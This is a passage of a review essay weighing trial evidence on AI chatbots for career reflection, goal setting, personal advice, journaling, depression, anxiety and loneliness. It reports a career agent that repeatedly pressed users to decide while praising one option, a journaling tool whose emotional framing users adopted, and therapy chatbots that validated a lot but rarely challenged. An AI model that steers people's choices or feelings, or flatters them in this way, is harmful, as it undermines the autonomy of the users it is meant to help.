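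Participants avoided choosing in 15.3% of their answers to the agent's requests to decide. After a second request, just over half of these exchanges ended in a decision. These decisions were less certain, averaging 3.82 on the five-point scale compared with about 4.3 for other decisions. The agent had also praised an option in nearly half of its requests to decide, which might have nudged people towards that option.

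Nepal and colleagues explain this with self-determination theory, which predicts that people commit less firmly to choices they make under outside pressure. In decades of experiments, people have also responded to conversational machines partly as if the machines were human. Ignoring a program's direct question can feel rude in a way that leaving a box blank on a form does not.

However, the link is observational, because nobody randomly assigned the number of demands. Indecisive people would have led the agent to ask more often and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. Adjusting for their initial doubt only partly solves this problem. The link was also the only result from 32 tests on 107 people that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It weakened to 0.13 when the researchers excluded the planning day, which had the most demands, and was not significant among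 the students (β = 0.10).

Repeated demands, counted separately, didn't significantly predict doubt either (β = 0.12), although they are central to the explanation. The main evidence against them is that they produced weaker decisions within the conversations. Nepal and colleagues also predicted that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but the results supported neither prediction.

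Even if the pressure did cause doubt, it would explain only a small part of the trial's results. The difference in doubt between the agent and form groups was the smallest in the table. People who received more demands were, if anything, slightly more committed at the end. The agent group's lower commitment and weaker sense of purpose must therefore have some other cause, perhaps something common to all the conversations, as Nepal and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment could settle whether the pressure causes doubt by randomly assigning some people to an agent that asks for each decision only once.

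### Setting goals with an AI coach

A preregistered trial of goal-setting was somewhat more favourable to the chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and US, to three groups. All were to set three goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. The second answered written questions about their background, what energised them and their priorities before setting goals. The third discussed the same subjects for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress.

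The table shows averages for the 323 people who returned and passed the attention checks. The specificity scores cover only the 292 whose written goals were available.

| Measure | No support | Written questions | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Felt guided through structured reflection (1 to 7) | 1.85 | 4.13 | 4.45 |
| Felt like a two-way conversation (1 to 7) | 1.60 | 1.97 | 5.07 |
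| Specificity of goals (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |

The coach produced significantly more progress than no support (d = 0.33). The written questions also produced more progress than no support, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.24). These results don't show that the coach was better than the questions, because the difference between the two was only 0.08 and could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit over no support seems to have come from thinking about one's goals in a structured way, with or without a chatbot.

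The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for dialogue, since the margin of error around that 0.08 runs from about −0.2 to 0.35. Dropout also complicates the comparison. The written questions had a compulsory minimum of 20 minutes, and of the 84 people who gave up during the first session, 53 were in that group. If those who stayed were unusually persistent, the questions would look more effective than they are. The dropout also suggests that people may find a conversation easier to finish than a long form, which matters outside a trial.

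Schimpf and colleagues propose that the coach helps by making people feel accountable. People who had talked to it felt more accountable for their progress than those who had answered the written questions (d = 0.43), and people who felt more accountable reported more progress. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, the coach's indirect effect through accountability was small, at 0.15 points on the seven-point progress scale.

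The title makes this sound more certain than it is. The researchers randomly assigned people to a coach or a form, but they didn't randomize how accountable people felt, and conscientious people might both feel more answerable and make more progress. The coach and the form also hardly differed overall, which left little for accountability to explain. In the same analysis, the indirect effect through accountability was not significant when the coach was compared with no support. People who feel answerable may also rate their own progress more generously.

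The clearest advantage of dialogue was that people's goals were more specific. "Get fitter" scores low on this measure, while "run five kilometres by the end of the month" scores high. The coach asked about vague wording and pressed for dates and results. This is evidence that dialogue can clarify what someone intends to do, although the analysis was exploratory and a language model did the scoring. The coach also helped word the goals, so some of the extra precision may have come from the coach rather than the person. The groups did not differ in how closely people's goals matched their own interests and values.

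Feeling accountable might help people pursue a goal they have already chosen but hinder them while they are still choosing. That would explain why this trial's results differ from those of the career trial, in which the agent's persistence was associated with more doubt. But neither trial tested this idea, and they also differed in their participants, chatbots and outcomes.

### Whether people follow AI advice, and whether it helps

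Many people want a chatbot to tell them what to do rather than ask them questions, and the advice they get seems fairly good. In two studies described in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' answers above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth.

People also act on a chatbot's advice, according to *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But the advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with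 a casual conversation with the chatbot.

The comparison group had casual conversations with a chatbot, so any benefit from company or novelty should have been similar in both groups. The trial therefore mainly tested whether the advice itself added anything. It did not compare the chatbot's advice with keeping a diary or with a friend's advice. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may already have been planning to do what it suggested.

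The advice could still have been good despite the lack of a lasting benefit, because general well-being two weeks later is a crude measure of a single conversation's effect. Someone who finally books a dental appointment on a chatbot's advice has made a good decision, but probably won't be any happier two weeks later. Leaving a bad relationship may even make a person feel worse at first. Still, the finding weakens the case for treating use of the advice as evidence that it helped. This matters because companies can measure use much more easily than benefit.

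People may also become readier to accept advice as they use a chatbot more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Participants gradually became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it had personal information about them, and rated it as more competent and useful. This could be a reasonable response to good advice or simply growing familiarity. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't show whether using one improved their decisions. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

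### Whose words and feelings they are

A chatbot that helps people express themselves may also influence what they believe they feel. Suppose a woman writes in her diary that dinner with her mother was tiring, then accepts a writing tool's suggestion to add that she felt resentful. "Resentful" might be the word she was looking for, or a plausible guess that shapes how she remembers the evening.

DiaryMate is an experimental journaling tool that uses a language model to write alongside the user. Nepal and colleagues report that people adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) write that the tool encourages people to look at an experience from several perspectives, but that users might rely too much on its emotional language.

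In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the term as the capacity to interpret one's own experiences and find meaning in them autonomously. They argue that reflection should start with the user, and that a tool should leave room for several interpretations instead of settling on one. Some commercial apps do the opposite. Mindsera, for example, automatically summarises a user's state of mind in figures such as 25% stress and 75% frustration. These figures are falsely precise, and they could end the user's own thinking about the day too early.

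Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 users of AI journaling apps. Thirteen disagreed that a diary entry would still reflect their own thoughts if an AI had reworded it. Still, 11 were open to suggestions but wanted the final say over what went into their journal. Fifteen found it very helpful when an AI expanded on their reflections, for instance with prompts, and 10 said the same of summaries and tags.

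There is a reasonable case for chatbots supplying words for users' feelings. People learn to describe their feelings partly from friends, novels and therapists, and this is not usually thought to make the feelings less real. A person who has always called every bad mood "stress" may understand herself better once she has the word "resentment". But she needs to be able to consider the word and reject it, which is harder when the chatbot writes the sentence for her than when it asks whether the word fits.

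Some designers avoid the problem by having the chatbot only ask questions, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their reappraisal chatbot. ExploreSelf, another experimental tool, generates new questions based on what users write about a personal challenge, and its users valued the flexible guidance, according to Cox and colleagues. The career agent also left most of the thinking to its users. Only two of the 6,491 messages from participants in the national study shared more than 20% of their wording with what the agent had just written, though this check would miss ideas that participants borrowed but reworded.

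But questions can steer people too. The career agent rarely told anyone what to choose, but it kept asking people to choose and often praised one of the options while asking. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for each decision only once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer and never praise an option in the message that asks for the decision. It would be easy to check in the transcripts whether an agent followed these rules.

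A chatbot that only asks questions can also be too gentle. One employee in the reappraisal study complained of too much validation and wanted to be challenged. Since instructions to challenge had so little effect on the career agent, Nepal and colleagues suggest using a second model only to raise one counterargument per session. They haven't tested whether this would help people think more clearly or just add to their doubts.

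## Whether chatbots relieve depression, anxiety and distress

Relief from distress needs to be tested separately from decision-making, because a person can feel better without having decided anything. Most trials find that people given a chatbot end up less depressed than people given nothing. The advantage is much harder to find when the comparison group also gets something, even just a workbook.

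### Therabot and the waitlist

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot. In 2025 they published a trial of it with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waitlist.

Among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waitlist. About 43% of the Therabot group's improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the chatbot probably accounts for the other 3.5 points. By eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, so the gap had lasted, though the waitlist group had also kept improving.

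The PHQ-9 scores each of nine symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A gap of 3.5 points is a little more than the drop in score when one daily symptom, such as poor sleep, disappears completely. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, gives about 3.3 points as the smallest change that usually matters to patients. By that standard, Therabot's average benefit is just large enough to matter.

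Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users and a 31% reduction for generalised anxiety. Neither figure subtracts the improvement in the waitlist group.

Comparing Therabot with a waitlist also can't show what caused the remaining 3.5 points. Expectation may account for some of the gap, because everyone in the trial knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The hours that Therabot users spent putting their troubles into words may also have contributed. The trial is good evidence that using Therabot is better than waiting, but it didn't test whether the chatbot's replies helped.

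Chatbots don't always work better than waiting, either. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. Over 12 weeks, depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial had only 76 participants and lost contact with 30 of them, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit. But its setting is relevant, because health services would most like to use chatbots for patients on waiting lists.

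### Six months with Mindsurf

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a much larger and longer trial. The researchers recruited 1,964 women in Mexico through Facebook and Instagram ads. All had at least mild distress, and none had a graduate degree or a high household income. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) techniques with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments.

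The other half got the app six months later. This is a waitlist, but over six months people mostly live as they normally would, and they were free to look for other help. The trial therefore comes close to comparing having the app with not having it.

Averaged over surveys at one, two and six months, the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. This effect is small by convention, but 50% of the app group had at least moderate depression by the usual cut-offs, compared with 62% of the other women. That is about one fewer case for every eight women offered the app. For anxiety, the figures were 34% and 43%. These averages include the 13% of the app group who never downloaded it.

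Severe symptoms also became less common, by 2.7 percentage points for depression and 2.3 for anxiety. If the chatbot had made a sizeable minority of users much worse, severe symptoms should have been more common in the app group, not less. A rare harm could still have gone unnoticed.

Women in the app group used the app for an average of only about four hours over the six months. The share who opened it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth and 10% in the last. Yet the benefit at six months was still 0.25 standard deviations, not much below the 0.30 at one month.

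After three months, Angelucci and colleagues also randomly chose half of the app group to lose access to everything except the mood diary. The women who kept full access used the app 39% more than those who lost it, but their mental health was no better. Many women had already stopped using the app by then, so losing access can't have changed much for them. Still, this is the best evidence so far for the third premise, that the gain outlasts the conversation.

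The lasting change was probably in people's habits. At two and six months, the app group more often did what the app recommended, such as breathing exercises, sleep routines, journaling and setting boundaries with other people. They also slept about 10 minutes longer a night, exercised slightly more and missed about one fewer day of work every three months. In the researchers' analysis, better sleep and healthier behaviour accounted for up to half of the improvement in mental health. But the researchers didn't randomly assign sleep or exercise, and people who feel better also tend to sleep better and go out more.

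The women gained about 0.2 standard deviations on a measure of agency, which combined how capable they felt of handling problems with how much control they thought they had over their lives. Their feelings of isolation fell by about the same amount. Among the symptom trials, this measure of agency is the closest to a direct measure of psychological constraint.

Women in the app group were also more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, by 5.2 percentage points, an increase of about a third. The increase was concentrated among women who had been more distressed at the start. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app may have made therapy easier to start, for example by making symptoms more manageable. The increase in therapy was too small to explain most of the improvement in mental health.

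The trial provides much less evidence on the second premise, because the app combined a chatbot with exercises and a diary. People spent most of their time in the app on conversations and guided exercises together, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the conversations. The researchers didn't see the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A third group with the exercises but no chatbot would have made it much easier to isolate the chatbot's effect.

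The answers could also be biased, since the women knew whether they had the app. To check, the researchers told a random subset what the study was meant to show, and this didn't make the measured effects larger. The women had also responded to an advertisement about emotional well-being, so the results may not apply to people who aren't interested in an app.

Even so, the effect was larger than experts had expected. In a forecasting survey, economists and mental health experts predicted an improvement of about 0.13 standard deviations at three weeks and 0.12 at eight. The app costs roughly $1 per user per month, and Angelucci and colleagues estimate that the reduction in missed work alone was worth almost six times the cost. They also give a figure of up to 400 times the cost, but that depends on valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000.

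### Kai and group therapy

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in April 2026, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waitlist. Lead author Anat Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026).

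The table shows how much better or worse the Kai group scored than each other group. The follow-up came three months after treatment ended, and its figures are from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

| Kai group's score | Against group therapy, 12 weeks | Against waitlist, 12 weeks | Against group therapy, follow-up | Against waitlist, follow-up |
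|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 2.17 lower | 2.15 lower | 1.65 lower | 2.08 lower |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | No clear difference | 1.99 lower | – | 1.79 lower |
| Well-being (0 to 100) | 5.72 higher | 9.16 higher | 6.08 higher | 10.13 higher |

Kai's advantage over group therapy in reducing anxiety was almost exactly the same as its advantage over the waitlist, which means that group therapy had no detectable effect on anxiety.

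That result is surprising for a 12-week course led by licensed psychologists, and the group size may help to explain it. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), each group had 20 students. A 90-minute session therefore gave students at most four and a half minutes each, on average, to speak. Kai's users could write whenever they liked and averaged 83 minutes a week, all of it about their own concerns.

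The gap in anxiety is also small. Kuta puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 3.7 points on the GAD-7, and students using Kai scored only about two points lower than the others. The Kai users' scores reportedly fell by only about one point. If so, roughly half of the gap arose because the other students became more anxious, and Kai mostly kept its users from getting worse rather than making them calmer. That may still be valuable, since the trial took place during prolonged national stress in Israel, as Shoshani points out.

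HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, of the students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of those using Kai fell below the cut-off, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. These figures are hard to reconcile with a two-point difference unless many of the students started just above the cut-off, where losing a point or two counts as recovery. In The Washington Times (2026), Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who wasn't involved in the trial, doubted that the numerical improvement meant people actually felt less anxious or depressed.

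The team registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about six weeks after the start date in the paper. The registration lists six primary outcomes, including substance use, which the researchers expected Kai to reduce, but the paper's abstract lists only the other five. This omission makes it harder to judge how selectively the abstract reports the results. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, so the lasting benefit is less certain than the benefit at 12 weeks.

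As with Mindsurf, how much the dialogue itself contributed is unknown. Kai sent daily check-ins and offered journaling tools, mindfulness practice and short exercises from several kinds of therapy. According to a release on EurekAlert! (2026), it also had a human support team available around the clock, which the system alerted when it detected acute distress.

Kai's users became less likely to say that they would seek traditional therapy, whereas Mindsurf's users in Mexico became more likely to attend it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns intention and the other behaviour, and students who feel better may reasonably see less need for a therapist. But given this difference, the Mindsurf result doesn't show that chatbots generally lead people towards therapy.

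Shoshani is more cautious than some of the coverage and told HCPLive that she wouldn't describe the chatbot as better than therapy. The registration describes a second experiment, a much harder test that would compare Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service.

### Workbooks and children's books

If the second premise is right, a chatbot should relieve distress more than the same material on paper. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) tested almost exactly this in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, by randomly assigning 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression to Limbic Care, a generative chatbot app that delivers CBT, or to digital workbooks with CBT content. Limbic, which makes the app, reports that engagement was 2.4 times as high with the app and lasted 3.8 times as long. But over six weeks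 the app was only as effective as the workbooks.

This result is informative because the company had good reason to hope for a different one. People preferred the chatbot to the workbook, or at least found it easier to keep using, but their higher engagement brought no additional relief. Similarly, in the career-reflection and goal-setting trials, a chatbot did about as well as written questions. The chatbot might bring more relief than the workbook over a longer period, once most people had abandoned their workbooks.

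A chatbot did no better than children's books in another trial. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Researchers gave half a generative chatbot about maternal health and sent the other half a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group's PHQ-9 depression scores were 0.23 points lower and their GAD-7 anxiety scores 0.10 points higher, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

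The trial may have found no benefit because the chatbot covered maternal health generally and wasn't designed as therapy. Participants also didn't need to be distressed to join, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. The trial's small size is a weaker explanation, because the margin of error rules out an average benefit of more than about one point on either scale, which is less than Mindsurf's effect on depression. The trial shows that giving people a helpful chatbot won't necessarily improve their mental health, but it doesn't show that therapy chatbots fail.

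Mothers who used the chatbot more also had higher anxiety scores. Perhaps anxious mothers asked more questions, or the answers gave them more to worry about. We can't tell which from the trial, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each mother used the chatbot.

An earlier pilot had a similar result. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* compared a chatbot with a book club over three months. Anxiety and stress fell significantly among the chatbot's users, but not significantly more than in the book club. The book club's members may have benefited from reading with their children and feeling supported. The pilot was too small to establish whether the chatbot helped more than the book club.

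### A therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT

Many people will never download a therapy app because they already have ChatGPT. Kuta and her colleagues compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT in a pilot trial of 147 adults. They recruited the participants online, some of them through a well-being app owned by the therapy chatbot's parent company.

One group used ChatMind, which follows solution-focused brief therapy. In each session it asks about the user's problem and hopes, then guides them to a solution or a small next step. A second group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Both groups were meant to have nine conversations over three weeks. The third group only filled in the questionnaires.

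Both chatbots beat no treatment on the PHQ-9, ChatMind by 2.67 points (d = 0.47) and ChatGPT by 2.47 (d = 0.44). ChatMind's advantage over ChatGPT was only 0.19 points, and the two didn't differ clearly on any other outcome. But the groups were small, so the margin of error runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, and the two could still differ by enough to matter.

The advantage over no treatment is also less certain than it looks. It didn't appear on a second questionnaire about the severity of depression and how much it interferes with life, or on the measures of anxiety and well-being. ChatMind's result on the PHQ-9 was just significant after correction for multiple testing (P = 0.046), but the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. The result would not have been significant in a standard two-sided test.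 More than a third of the participants did not complete the final survey.

Among ChatGPT users, 62% completed all their sessions, compared with 39% of ChatMind users. Kuta suggests that ChatMind was harder to access, because people needed a promo code, and that its structured sessions may have felt less flexible. The difference may also partly reflect how the team counted sessions, since ChatGPT users confirmed their own each week, while the team used the app's records for ChatMind.

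If a larger trial confirmed that the two are equally good, the result would be awkward for companies selling therapy chatbots but reassuring about the general-purpose chatbots that people mostly use. It wouldn't show that ordinary use is equally helpful, because the ChatGPT group had instructions, a schedule and reminders twice a week, and most people who confide in ChatGPT have none of these.

### How large the benefit is

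The trials measured depression on scales similar enough for their results to be compared. The last column shows how many more points the chatbot group's score fell than the comparison group's.

| Chatbot | People in the trial | Comparison | Length | Additional fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
| ChatMind | 147 | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
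| ChatGPT | 147 | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Kai | 995 | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 | App six months later | 6 months | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Wysa | 76 | Waiting for therapy | 12 weeks | 0.0 |
| ChatMind | 147 | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 | Children's books | 12 months | 0.2 |

Among trials with untreated comparison groups, the larger ones found smaller effects, except for the small Wysa trial. This pattern is common in medicine because small trials give more erratic results, and researchers and journals are keener to publish the striking ones. But the participants also differed. Therabot's figure comes from people with depression, whose scores had more room to fall. Angelucci and colleagues describe Therabot's effect as about 1.5 points, the same as Mindsurf's, but the published averages imply more than twice that.

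For someone with mild to moderate symptoms, the safest guess is probably an average benefit of one and a half to two points over no treatment. Most patients would not notice a difference that small, but some people will gain much more than others.

Reviews of the whole field report more favorable results. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations, about twice Mindsurf's effect, but had small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and well-being. Trials in the field are typically small and short, though. In a 2023 meta-analysis that Angelucci and colleagues cite, the median trial had 148 people and lasted four weeks.

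Many of the pooled trials tested older chatbots with scripted replies. One was the first Woebot trial, in which students did better on depression after two weeks than a group who only received information (d = 0.44), but no better on anxiety, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Even a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of generative chatbots, Kuta notes. The pooled figures are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, which could be better or worse.

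The results of the newer trials differ most from those of the older ones on anxiety. Kai reduced it by about two points and Mindsurf by about 0.2 standard deviations. Shoshani attributes this to chatbots being available when anxiety flares up, such as before an exam or late at night, when a therapist isn't. This is plausible, but it would apply to the scripted chatbots as well.

### How well chatbots conduct therapy

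Some researchers have assessed how well chatbots do therapy rather than whether users improve. They score transcripts on scales that supervisors use for human therapists.

In an early test, a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, each held a 45-minute text session with someone playing a patient. Then 75 mental health professionals rated the transcripts without knowing that one of the therapists was an AI. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skillful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

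By August 2026 the comparison was closer. Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University had 65 students with mild or moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each complete a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second language model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, then to trying a technique and finishing. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum of 66 points and a usual competence threshold of 40.

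The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across 18 earlier studies (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Its average did not differ significantly from that of therapists in the six best human studies. The chatbot was therefore roughly as good as an average therapist in research, but unreliable from one session to the next.

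The chatbot scored better than the humans on general skills such as showing empathy and validating feelings, but worse on the technical part of CBT, which involves spotting the belief behind a problem, leading someone to question it, and fitting the method to the person. In the debtor's case, it would be good at saying how stressful hidden debts must be, but less good at noticing that everything depends on an untested prediction about his wife. The career-reflection agent had the same weakness, as it praised people a lot and hardly challenged them.

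These scores also have weaknesses. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, the scale was designed for recordings in which raters could hear the patient, and the human scores came from different patients with different problems.

Better software may already have closed the technical gap. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) added a layer of clinical reasoning to general-purpose models. In a randomised, double-blind comparison, the resulting agents scored higher than licensed CBT therapists and 43% higher than the general-purpose models alone. The work comes from Limbic, whose earlier app relieved symptoms no better than workbooks did. The two systems differ, but the earlier result is a good reason not to treat a high score for technique as proof that patients recover. Herbener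 also distinguishes between technique and recovery when discussing his own results.

### Whether a bond with the chatbot causes improvement

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between patient and therapist. It includes trust, a personal bond, and agreement on the goals of therapy and how to reach them. Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more, and many therapists think the relationship itself is part of the treatment.

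People report something similar with chatbots. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* reports average alliance scores of 3.36 out of 5, and 3.80 for the bond alone, close to the scores in CBT with a human therapist. Kai's users rated it about as warm and competent as the other students rated their group therapists. However, the Kai questionnaire covered warmth, empathy and professionalism, which relate more to liking the chatbot than to agreeing on goals.

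It is much less clear that the bond reduces symptoms. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more (β = 0.31), and students who used it more improved more (β = −0.58, negative because symptoms fell). Multiplying the two gives −0.18, the indirect effect of alliance on symptoms that ReachMD reports. This effect is causal only if stronger alliance increased use and more use reduced symptoms, but the researchers randomly assigned neither alliance nor amount of use.

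Causation could easily run the other way, since a student whose anxiety eases in the second week has a good reason to think well of Kai and keep using it. The registered plan was to ask students about Kai's supportive qualities at three months, after most of the use those qualities were supposed to explain. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* also found that people with a stronger alliance used chatbots more often (ρ = 0.26), but it surveyed them at only one point in time, so the direction is uncertain there too.

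Two of the trials test the second step better, because random assignment led some people to use a chatbot more. In Mexico, the women who kept full access used the app 39% more but were no better off. Limbic's users engaged far more than people with workbooks but improved by the same amount. Angelucci and colleagues also found that the women who improved most weren't the ones who used the app most. If more use doesn't bring more relief, a bond that works by increasing use won't bring much relief either.

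Alliance might still help in other ways, such as by making people take an exercise seriously the first time they try it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same exercises and randomly varying the chatbot's warmth. Until then, high alliance scores mainly show that people like these chatbots. Developers have a commercial reason to make them likeable, whether or not that helps anyone recover.

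### Who was left out of the trials

This evidence includes few of the people clinicians worry about most. The Kai trial excluded students with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder, and anyone in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication. Kuta excluded anyone being treated for a psychiatric condition. Herbener and colleagues excluded students with severe distress or any diagnosed disorder, partly because a chatbot's replies can be unpredictable.

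Mindsurf's trial included women with severe distress, and the Therabot trial included people with diagnosed depression, but professionals monitored both trials. Mindsurf's staff reviewed a sample of conversations with the names removed, and a separate AI system looked for signs of acute distress. Someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot at home has none of this monitoring, although the developers have built in some automatic safeguards.

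Excluding people at risk is right in an early trial, but it means that good average results can't show that chatbots are safe for those people, who may get dangerous replies in a crisis. The trials are also too small to detect rare harms among the people they did include. ReachMD reports no serious adverse events among Kai's 336 users, but with a group of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, which would be 9,000 people for an app with a million users.

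Some conditions may also need a different kind of help. Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Treatment for the disorder often involves going back over the trauma gradually with a therapist. Shoshani says the platform wasn't designed for that and that trauma may need closer clinical judgement.

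## Whether chatbots reduce loneliness

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. It differs from being alone. A retired man who sees his daughter once a week may want nothing more, while a student in a crowded hall of residence may feel that nobody there knows her. It also differs from a bad mood, which a good film can lift without bringing anyone closer.

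These differences matter for the third premise, that the gain lasts beyond the conversation and carries over into the rest of the user's life. A chatbot could cheer the student up every evening from September to December without her having any more friends at the end.

Studies of chatbots and loneliness find different results over minutes, weeks and months, partly because they measure different things. A rating taken right after a chat mostly reflects how comforting the conversation was. For people to feel less lonely after a few weeks, that comfort would need to have produced something more lasting, such as a sense of having someone to turn to. Over months, the effect may depend more on whether using the chatbot leaves people with less time for each other or less reason to get in touch.

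### Relief within minutes

Fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot seems to make people feel less lonely. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues built a companion chatbot called Jessie on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They randomly assigned people recruited online to talk to Jessie, talk to another participant, talk to Jessie while being told it was a person, watch YouTube, or do nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

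| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, but the groups were too small to show that the two are equally effective. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 6.6 points on the difference, so the stranger could have helped twice as much as the chatbot or hardly at all. The chatbot's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube could also be due to chance.

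A later experiment with 1,381 people gives firmer evidence of short-term relief. Everyone talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4, but the researchers varied its instructions. One version, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. A general assistant gave formal, task-focused help, and a restricted assistant would only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the general assistant, but didn't change significantly with the restricted one.

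De Freitas and colleagues think Jessie's advantage came mainly from making people feel heard, meaning they felt it understood them and responded with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, Jessie scored 71, the general assistant 25 and the restricted assistant 12. Statistically, feeling heard explained more of the advantage than how competently Jessie handled the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, but people rated their loneliness and how heard they felt in the same sitting, and those who had just cheered up may have rated the chatbot's listening more generously.

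Participants who rate their loneliness before and after chatting may also guess what the researchers hope to find. The team therefore ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only after the conversation. People who had talked to Jessie still rated themselves 11.3 points less lonely than those who had talked to the restricted assistant (d = 0.40).

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also found that the companion chatbot did better than journaling. This is one of the few results in which dialogue did more than writing, so it supports the second premise, at least for the first 15 minutes.

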